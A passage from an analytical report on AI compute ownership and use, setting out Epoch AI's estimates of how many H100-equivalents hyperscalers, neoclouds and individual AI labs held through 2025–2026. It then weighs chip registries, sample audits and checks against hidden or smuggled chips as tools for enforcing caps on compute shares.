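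Purchases reported in the news can cover more than chips, so Epoch AI doesn't simply add them up. For example, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a site in Texas. That would be $100,000 per chip, about twice the usual price even with networking included, so the sum probably covers more than those chips. Epoch AI relies more on Oracle's total capital spending, which was about half of Meta's. Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment, so Epoch AI assigns it 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales.

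CoreWeave discloses enough for a much firmer estimate. It had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 MW a year later. Epoch AI estimated the power each GPU needs, assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and converted the added megawatts into GPUs. It estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e, including chips still waiting for power, with an interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed GPUs would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

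### Ownership at the end of 2025

Putting the estimates together gives the following division of the 20 million H100e sold.

| Owner | H100e | Share | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2M | 71% | – |
| Alphabet alone (included above) | 5.0M | 25% | 3.1M to 4.5M for its TPUs |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.15M | 5% to 6% | 450,000 to 620,000 for Huawei's 2025 chips |
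| CoreWeave | 0.85M | 4% | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| Buyers of smuggled chips in China | 0.66M | 3% | 300,000 to 1.6M |
| xAI | 0.55M | 3% | – |
| Everyone else | about 2.6M | 13% | – |

Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while a post in its newsletter gives lower figures of 60% and two-thirds. Both pairs show a rise, but if a rule set a threshold between two-thirds and 71%, the result would depend on which figure the regulator used.

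Alphabet's lead looks secure. TPUs make up about three-quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so the main uncertainty is how many it has. Alphabet would own about 22% of the world total at the low end of the TPU interval and about 27% at the high end, both far above a 15% cap on ownership. Comparing two large Nvidia customers is harder, because any error in Nvidia's total sales affects both estimates.

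Independent estimates of the whole market are scarce. Dean's forecast put the world total at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's data imply for that date. The two estimates treat older and weaker chips differently, and Dean wrote before Nvidia and Amazon published their counts. He gave Google 21% of the total, not far from Epoch AI's 25% a year later. Both estimates rely on mostly the same public evidence, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

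### The owners nobody has named

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or more than 3 million H100e, remains after subtracting what the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and official Chinese buyers purchased. Smuggled chips probably account for some of it, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. That leaves about 2.5 million H100e, or an eighth of the world's total, in Epoch AI's "Other" category without a named owner.

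Epoch AI thinks neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. There are dozens of neoclouds, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. The other owners include research institutions and businesses that buy chips for their own use. Some of these owners take part in "sovereign AI" projects.

A company with 10% of the world's compute is unlikely to be among the unidentified owners, because it would need 2 million H100e, or four-fifths of the unassigned compute. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so each of those probably has well below CoreWeave's 4% share. The missing ownership data matter more for a cap on states than for a cap on companies. A government could have influence over many small owners, and Epoch AI's data don't give the country for most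 chips.

### Changes in 2026

Nvidia has published more about its customers since the quarter to April 2026, when it began dividing data-center revenue into "Hyperscale" and a second category for AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. In May, it put Hyperscale at $105.6 billion for the fiscal year to January 2026, or 55% of data-center revenue, close to what Epoch AI had assumed for the five hyperscalers. In August, Nvidia reclassified some of the revenue, which raised Hyperscale for the same year to $123.8 billion, or 64%.

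The year's sales hadn't changed, but $18 billion had moved from one category to the other. If the five hyperscalers accounted for the whole $18 billion, they would own roughly 0.9 million H100e more than Epoch AI estimates, and their share of the world total would be about 75% instead of 71%. But Nvidia may be counting other buyers, because on its May earnings call it described the category as the public cloud and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which doesn't limit it to five. A regulator would need the names of the companies in each category before using these figures.

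The count of chips should be less affected. Nvidia also combined gaming, cars and its other smaller businesses into one segment, but Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters under both systems and found that the new segment was the sum of the old ones. Nvidia also still reports compute and networking separately, at $60 billion and $15 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Epoch AI can therefore still do the first step of its calculation.

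Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, the successors to Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Analysts will have to guess how many chips that revenue represents until reliable reports of their prices appear.

The customers that outsiders know least about are also buying a larger share of Nvidia's output. Companies outside the Hyperscale category accounted for 44% of data-center revenue in that quarter, up from 31% a year earlier. In August, Huang called this part of the market "invisible to everybody", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers, Make Room*. He has an interest in persuading investors that demand is broader than it looks, and some of these buyers, such as CoreWeave, are quite visible. But if the trend continues, Epoch AI's "Other"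 category will probably grow.

Ownership shares from the end of 2025 are out of date. In the nine months to October 2026, Nvidia's data-center business took in $272 billion, nearly three-quarters as much as in the previous four fiscal years combined. Google also no longer owns every TPU. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt planned for 2026 would take about 600,000 TPUv7s, or 1.4 million H100e. Counting those chips as Google's would overstate Google's share and hide the first large fleet that Anthropic owns.

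## Estimates of how much compute each AI lab uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute at the end of 2025, so ownership figures are of little use for estimating how much they had. Ownership figures also overstate how much compute the AI labs inside Google and Meta can use. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American labs had available for research, training and serving their models.

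| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38M | 1.74M | 1.25M to 2.19M | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42M | 1.58M | 1.01M to 2.55M | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.21M | 1.19M | 0.84M to 1.72M | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25M | 1.00M | 0.61M to 1.64M | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (announcement) | – | 0.62M | 0.55M to 0.70M | 1.3 |
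| SpaceXAI (methodology) | 0.20M | 0.64M | 0.59M to 0.79M | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI appears twice because Epoch AI gives two estimates, 615,000 H100e in its announcement and 635,000 in its methodology, a difference of about 3%. The estimates probably come from different versions of the model, because the announcement's low end of 551,000 is slightly below the 554,000 that Epoch AI treats as certain in the methodology for SpaceX's two main sites. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release and doesn't explain the difference.

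The intervals are narrowest for SpaceXAI and OpenAI because SpaceX has published chip counts for its data centers and OpenAI has published its total power capacity. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses. OpenAI's central estimate is a little higher than Google DeepMind's, but if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute.

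### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI says the capacity of its data centers grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached about 1.9 GW, by its own estimate, when 2025 ended. Epoch AI converts gigawatts to chips by assuming that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips that Nvidia sells outside China. OpenAI mostly signs multi-year contracts, so chips stay in its fleet once they arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity added each year powers that year's mix of Nvidia chips, and adds up the chips from each year.

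Five inputs to the calculation are uncertain:

| Input | Central value | 90% interval | Reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1,900 MW | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW | OpenAI published it to the nearest 0.1 GW |
| Meaning of "capacity" | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 | It could include cooling and other overheads |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 | Nobody outside has checked it |
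| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters | It determines how many chips are Blackwells |
| IT power beyond the servers | × 1.14 | × 1.00 to 1.35 | Network switches and other equipment also draw power |

The first three inputs turn the disclosed 1,900 MW into about 1,950 MW of IT power, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW. The next step is to work out how many chips that power supports. An H100 or H200 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power, and multiplying by 1.14 for the other equipment gives 1,453 watts. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts by the same method. With about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, 1,950 MW supports roughly 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells. Each Hopper counts as one H100e and each Blackwell as 2.53, so the total is:

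680,000 + 460,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million. It is lower partly because OpenAI's oldest chips include A100s, which do much less computing per watt.

Rounding barely changes the result. Moving any one of the other four inputs from the low end of its range to the high end changes the result by between 33% and 44%, so none of them dominates. The errors partly cancel when they are independent, so the high end of the final interval is less than twice the low end.

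The most one-sided uncertainty in the estimate is whether OpenAI's "capacity" means IT power or the power of whole facilities. Data-center companies usually quote IT power, and Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on OpenAI having done so. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million H100e, below the published interval.

### OpenAI's cloud bill as a check

A second method starts from money. News reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025, so the annual total understates what OpenAI was paying by December. On a smooth growth curve through the two totals, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by then. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a rental price gives the number of chips:

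$24 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ $1.70 per H100e-hour ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The $1.70 price is only illustrative. Epoch AI's version uses a range of prices and growth curves and gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The 1.64 million figure is within 6% of the estimate from power.

The power and spending estimates use different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that fits the spending better. The estimates also agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI stated its capacity for specific dates, while the spending method requires guessing how fast spending grew within each year.

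Nvidia's annual report is less specific. In it, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase. Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming a big customer, but Nvidia didn't say whether it used a threshold here.

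### How much of Google's fleet DeepMind uses

Google publishes neither the power capacity nor the budget of its AI lab, so Epoch AI starts with all the chips Alphabet owns and works down:

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The estimate of owned chips ranges from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. The running fraction, which depends on the deployment lag, could be from 55% to 88%, and DeepMind's fraction could be from 32% to 67%. Assuming the three errors are independent, we can estimate how much the final interval would shrink if Google revealed just one of these numbers.

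| If outsiders knew exactly | DeepMind's interval would be roughly |
|---|---|
| None of the three (as now) | 1.0M to 2.55M H100e |
| How many chips Alphabet owns | 1.0M to 2.45M H100e |
| What fraction is running | 1.05M to 2.35M H100e |
| What fraction DeepMind uses | 1.2M to 2.1M H100e |

More than 60% of the error in the estimate of DeepMind's compute (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) comes from uncertainty about how Google divides its chips internally, which no outsider sees. A perfect registry of Google's chips would therefore barely improve the estimate.

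The 46% combines separate guesses for the cloud and internal halves of Google's compute. Google hasn't made clear whether it measured this split by power, spending or operations per second.

In the cloud half, DeepMind's models share chips with outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models use 35% of this half, with a range of 20% to 60%. It reasons that business use of Gemini is unlikely to have needed more than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic was probably using fewer than that to serve all its customers, and Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, as a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures suggests.

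Epoch AI's central guess for the internal half is 57%, with a range of 40% to 80%. Some evidence suggests a higher share. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include some legal, staffing and charitable costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, about $8 billion of it on compute, and used around 900,000 H100e for that work. DeepMind's chips cost less per operation, so it could plausibly have used 1 million H100e for research alone. That would be about 58% of the internal half, not counting the chips that run Gemini for consumers.

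SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute, or 80% of the half that Google uses internally. But that share plus consumer use of Gemini would leave almost nothing for advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and presumably needs a lot of AI compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 57% of internal compute is a compromise. If the true figure were 80% and nothing else changed, DeepMind would have had almost 2 million H100e and probably more compute than OpenAI.

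### Anthropic's power and its bills

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for 52% of the power and that the rest went to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which do more computing per megawatt. This mix averages 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 MW comes to 1.19 million H100e.

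About four-fifths of the error comes from the power figure. The chip mix matters much less, because raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%.

Reported spending suggests that Anthropic's fleet is smaller than the memo indicates. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent. Bias in the memo probably doesn't explain the mismatch. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI was promoting its compute advantage to investors, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. If it did, Anthropic's true capacity would be even further above what the spending suggests.

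One possible explanation is that Anthropic added much of its compute late in the year, which we can now test using its IPO prospectus. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) puts the full-year total at $7.3 billion, slightly more than the earlier reports. Freedom Bunker is a weak source that relays press accounts of leaked drafts, but if its figure is right, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much as in the first.

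Late growth explains only part of the gap. Anthropic spent at an average annual rate of $10 billion in the second half of 2025 and about $13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its rate was probably near $12 billion at the end of 2025. That is half of OpenAI's rate at the time, which was $24 billion if its spending grew smoothly. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

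Cheaper chips could account for the rest. OpenAI's $24 billion a year for 1.74 million H100e works out to about $1.60 per H100e-hour. Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.15, or 28% less, to get 1.19 million H100e for $12 billion. That seems plausible for a fleet made up largely of Amazon's and Google's own chips, whose price doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin. At OpenAI's price, $12 billion would have paid for only 860,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

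Evidence from Amazon suggests that Anthropic used a lot of Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus built for Anthropic had about 700,000 of the chips at the end of 2025. Supplying half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW would have taken about 58% of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed, a plausible share for Amazon's largest outside customer. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites a source who put Anthropic's Amazon bill at $1.35 billion in 2024, more than half of its reported cloud spending that year.

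### Meta's recommenders and SpaceX's data centers

Meta's case is similar to Google's, except that Meta has no cloud business. Its running fleet of 1.72 million H100e serves both its AI lab and its recommender systems. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the fleet to the lab and adds 91,000 H100e of rented compute. The split between the lab and the recommenders causes around 70% of the error in the fleet part of the estimate.

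The 52% may be too high. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to the lab, but only a small part of what Meta had before then. Meta's owned fleet grew from about 0.83 to 2.31 million H100e during the year, so half of the growth is 740,000 H100e. Adding the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta said it would use for frontier models in 2024 brings the lab to 840,000, or 36% of the fleet. Applying that share to the running chips would give the lab about 0.7 million H100e, including the rented compute, instead of 1 million.

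SemiAnalysis's figures may also understate the lab's compute. Meta Superintelligence Labs didn't exist under that name in 2024, so it isn't clear what SemiAnalysis counted for that year. Meta also recruited heavily for the lab in the second half of 2025 and could have reassigned older chips to it. Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but outsiders don't know how many people he counts as researchers or which compute he meant.

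SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate, because before May 2026 the lab presumably used everything in SpaceX's two Colossus data centers. One of the two main uncertainties is whether a second group of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 had started running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives this a one-in-three chance. The other is how much compute the lab rented elsewhere. SpaceX's accounts combine cloud rentals with other infrastructure costs, but the total grew by only about $1.8 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI allows for just 30,000 to 120,000 H100e outside Colossus.

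### Errors outside the intervals

A 90% interval usually suggests that the true value would fall inside it nine times out of ten. Nobody can check whether that holds here, because no lab has published how many chips it uses. Epoch AI chose the ranges for DeepMind's and Meta's allocations by judgment, and Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in its inputs. Running the model many times shows the combined effect of those judgments but doesn't make them more accurate. Amazon's own count of its Trainium2 chips is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so the true value can be far from the middle of an estimated range.

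The intervals are also based on a single definition of use. Counting the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models could bring OpenAI to 2.2 million H100e, the top of its interval. In May, Epoch AI had thought these chips might add 50%, which would bring OpenAI to 2.6 million. A regulator could remove this kind of uncertainty by defining use precisely, but it would then need data that fit the definition.

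Some errors would affect the estimates for several labs at once. If chips took longer to install in 2025 than Epoch AI assumes, its estimates for DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would all be too high, though OpenAI's by less. Treating the errors as independent when adding up the five labs' compute would therefore make the total look more certain than it is.

Epoch AI hasn't yet estimated the compute of any Chinese lab, which it attributes to its greater familiarity with American companies. It believes the five labs it covers had the most compute, and that is probably right for 2025. All Chinese companies together had about 1.8 million H100e, including smuggled chips, so a single lab would have needed more than half of that to match Meta's lab. A Chinese lab could also rent chips abroad, but the estimates of China's holdings don't show how many. Epoch AI also leaves out the in-house labs at Microsoft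 and Amazon, either of which could use a very large number of chips if its parent company allocated them.

### Growth since the end of 2025

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed the September estimates as the latest. All the newer evidence is indirect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount. In some outside forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic each reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI thinks this points to roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

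Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, at fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. You puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. Even if spending stayed level in the fourth quarter, Anthropic's total for 2026 would be about $29 billion, or 58% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion, up from 42% the year before.

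The number of chips that money pays for is much harder to estimate. At the $1.15 per H100e-hour that Anthropic seems to have paid in late 2025, $40 billion a year would rent about 4 million H100e. But prices have risen sharply. Google's deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, comes to $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $40 billion would rent only 1 million H100e, fewer than Anthropic already had at the end of 2025. Most of Anthropic's contracts are older and presumably cheaper, so the actual number should be well inside this range. The prospectus doesn't narrow the range, because Anthropic didn't disclose its compute in gigawatts or how that compute divides among different chips.

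Renting out chips can quickly change how much compute a lab has left, as happened at SpaceX. In September, Elon Musk listed the chips at Colossus 1 and 2 (quoted in Heffernan, *SpaceX*), which add up to about 1.7 million H100e. By October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX had grown from about $45 billion for the first deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. At the price Google pays, the increase could cover around 230,000 Blackwell chips, or almost 600,000 H100e. SpaceX was still adding chips, so SpaceXAI's own compute could have risen or fallen since the summer.

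The method for OpenAI will also need revision. It assumes an all-Nvidia fleet, which was reasonable for 2025, but OpenAI has since agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and chips that it buys or leases directly won't fit a model based on hourly cloud prices.

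In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a new kind of disclosure, in which labs report how they allocate their compute. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Percentages alone wouldn't reveal how much compute Anthropic has. But if Google or Meta reported what share of the company's compute goes to its AI lab, outsiders would have the number they are missing, which could help with the largest source of error in these estimates.

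OpenAI's share of the world's running compute has probably risen in 2026. If OpenAI reaches 5 or 6 GW by the end of the year and fills the added power with chips like the GB200, it will have 5.4 to 6.6 million H100e. A full fourfold increase in its compute would bring it to 7 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would put the world's running compute near 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. If the world total instead triples, as it roughly did in 2025, it will be 48 million. These figures put OpenAI's share at 11% to 18%, compared with 11% a year earlier.

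## Chip registries and the tracking of individual chips

Estimates from company accounts leave about an eighth of the world's AI compute without a named owner and depend on guesses about prices and product mixes. A chip registry would replace those guesses with a list of every AI chip's model, owner and location. Adding up the entries would give each owner's compute and the world total.

No registry of individual AI chips seems to exist yet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of AI chips that leave the country. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. BIS requires inventory logs only from certain pre-approved data centers abroad, which must also report twice a year.

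A registry of chip owners wouldn't show who rents the chips, so OpenAI would hardly appear in it. The registry would give direct evidence of an actor's share under a cap on ownership, and under a cap on use it would at least give a more accurate world total.

### Keeping the ledger

Suppose Nvidia makes a GB200, worth about 2.5 H100e, that ends up with Northwind, the invented company from earlier sections. A working registry would record four kinds of event.

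| Event | Who reports it | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nvidia | The world total rises by 2.5 H100e |
| Sale to a server maker, then to Northwind | Seller and buyer | The 2.5 H100e move to the buyer's total |
| Move from Ohio to Malaysia | Northwind | Northwind's total stays the same, but the two countries' totals change |
| Scrapping | Northwind and an independent witness | Northwind's total and the world total both fall |

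If seller and buyer both have to report a sale, a false report takes two companies instead of one.

Lawmakers would have to decide which chips to register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes including every chip above a threshold of computing power. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities, to protect individuals' privacy. Either rule could leave out most gaming cards. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as one chip. Each Blackwell contains two pieces of silicon, and an owner who counted them separately, as Nvidia's chief executive did, would appear to have twice as many chips as one who counted each Blackwell once.

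Each chip also needs an identifier. People can forge a label, so Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers only as a quick screen and then confirm a chip's identity with a cryptographic key inside it. This second check works only if the chip is switched on.

The proposals differ on when a chip is first registered. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners and data-center operators register the chips they have, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* starts at manufacture. Starting at manufacture is much better for measuring shares, because the world total then doesn't depend on the owners' honesty. If a chip disappears later, its serial number stays in the registry under the last known owner, and the regulator can ask that owner where it went. With registration by owners alone, nobody would know that a chip was missing.

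A chipmaker could under-report its production. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers this possibility, along with undeclared machines in known factories and secret factories, and suggests continuously monitoring what enters and leaves each plant. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Hidden production seems a minor worry for a cap on American labs. To hide 1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, a chipmaker would have had to conceal about 80,000 GB200s, worth around $3 billion, from its auditors as well as the registry.

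Sales are harder to follow than production. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few major distributors supply a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, and following the full paper trail of every chip wouldn't be feasible. A registry could put some of the burden on sellers by keeping each chip under the seller's name until the buyer confirms that it has arrived. A reseller with 5,000 chips registered to it but none in stock would then have to explain where they went.

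Owners near a cap might report working chips as scrapped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore proposes verifying that chips have been decommissioned, following the model used for chemical and nuclear materials. A simple first check is to compare the number of chips reported dead with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year. At that rate, a company with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, so a report of 50,000 dead chips would justify an inspection. However, the rate comes from a single site, and a company could have an innocent reason for reporting so many, such as retiring an old generation all at once.

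### Auditing a sample

An auditor doesn't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a company's list are gone, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks 29 at random has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same for a fleet of 10,000 chips as for a fleet of a million.

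Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing these checks by courier. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. The burden on owners would be modest, because data centers already swap out failed chips and BIS could lend replacements. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake, so the plan might start in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

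A company near a share cap has an incentive to hide chips, which return requests wouldn't detect. Those requests test whether a company still has the chips it claims to have, so picking serial numbers from Northwind's list would never reveal chips missing from that list. Inspectors would instead have to pick chips at random in Northwind's data centers and look them up in the registry. The same formula applies, with *f* as the fraction of chips in the data centers that aren't registered to Northwind. This only works in buildings that the inspectors know about.

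A careful inspector will check more than serial numbers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included a faked inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the staff they meet and confirm that the equipment runs.

### Chips sold before the registry began

The registry would also have to cover about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, plus everything sold since. Starting with the largest owners would cover most of the older chips, because the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of the end-of-2025 total. These companies presumably know what they have. Chipmakers could supply the serial numbers from their past sales, so the regulator could see which chips no owner had claimed.

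Even a registry that covered only newly sold chips would become useful fairly soon if sales kept growing. If the total tripled every year, as it roughly did in 2025, chips sold before the registry began would make up a third of the total after one year and 11% after two. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, they would still make up 16% after two years. Leaving them out would make the registry too inaccurate to compare companies with similar shares. It would also understate the shares of companies that already had large fleets by 2025, such as Google and Microsoft, and overstate those of companies that started buying later.

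### Who would run it

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an ownership registry as highly feasible and achievable within a year, and lists Shavit (2023) among earlier works on the idea. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. They thought it could show precisely how much compute various actors have, because few companies make the chips.

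Later proposals tie the registry more closely to enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes logging what each chip is for and having certified auditors review records of how the owner uses it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building the records from export licenses, with each seller naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry to the accounting of nuclear material, which follows each item from production to destruction. It also mentions a proposal to record serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make old entries hard to alter but would not prevent someone from entering false ones.

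BIS is the most obvious body to run a registry. It already receives export filings, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building on its existing powers, as do Avellar and Grunewald. But BIS is short of money and its technology is outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think wouldn't fully close the gap. They would let private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

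The more serious limitation for a share cap is that BIS's job is to control exports, so even a perfect BIS registry could omit the American data centers where OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI do most of their work. Covering chips sold and used in the United States would probably take a new law.

An international registry could in principle cover the most chips, but it would need China's cooperation. The United States could cover most AI compute alone by requiring American chip designers to register every chip they make, wherever they sell it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD supplied about 96% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A regulator could add an estimate for Huawei and Cambricon, and even if those two companies had sold twice as much as estimated, the world total would be less than 4% too low.

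Small owners make chips more laborious to track. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers to cloud services, which would leave fewer owners to track. This would make the registry more accurate, but it would also increase the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips. That is a reason for caution if the purpose of a cap is to make compute less concentrated.

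### How missing chips distort a share

Suppose a fraction *u* of the world's compute is missing from the registry and none of it belongs to the actor. The registry then contains all of the actor's compute but only 1 − *u* of the world's. A true share *s* appears as:

apparent share = *s* ÷ (1 − *u*)

If a tenth of the world's compute is missing, a company with 15% appears to have 16.7%. If some of the missing chips are the actor's own, and *h* is their fraction of the world total, the formula becomes:

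apparent share = (*s* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

Suppose Northwind truly has 3 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 15%.

| What the registry misses | Northwind's registered compute | Registered world total | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0M | 20M | 15.0% |
| 2M H100e of other owners | 3.0M | 18M | 16.7% |
| 1M H100e of Northwind's own | 2.0M | 19M | 10.5% |
| 1.7M of other owners and 0.3M of Northwind's | 2.7M | 18M | 15.0% |

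If the registry misses a tenth of Northwind's compute and a tenth of everyone else's, the gaps don't change Northwind's measured share. That won't happen often, because a company near a cap would have more reason to hide chips than other owners do.

An actor's own hidden chips distort its measured share far more than the same number of chips hidden by others. Northwind would have to hide 1.1 million H100e, over a third of its fleet, to appear to be at a 10% cap. That would be hard to keep secret from employees, suppliers and the electricity company. But a company with a true share of 10.5% would need to hide only about 110,000 H100e, or 5% of its fleet.

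If chips are registered at manufacture, a regulator can calculate an actor's share by dividing its chips by all chips made, minus those scrapped. This removes most of the error caused by other owners' chips missing from the count. Registration also limits how much compute the actor could be hiding. If 13% of the world's compute is registered to Northwind and another 3% has no confirmed owner, Northwind's true share is between 13% and 16%, provided that the confirmed entries are correct.

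### Chips smuggled to China

The scale of smuggling gives some idea of how large the gaps could be, because smuggled chips have gone missing from their sellers' and buyers' records despite laws that already forbid smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were physically moved into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure, cited earlier, combines two estimates of the same quantity.

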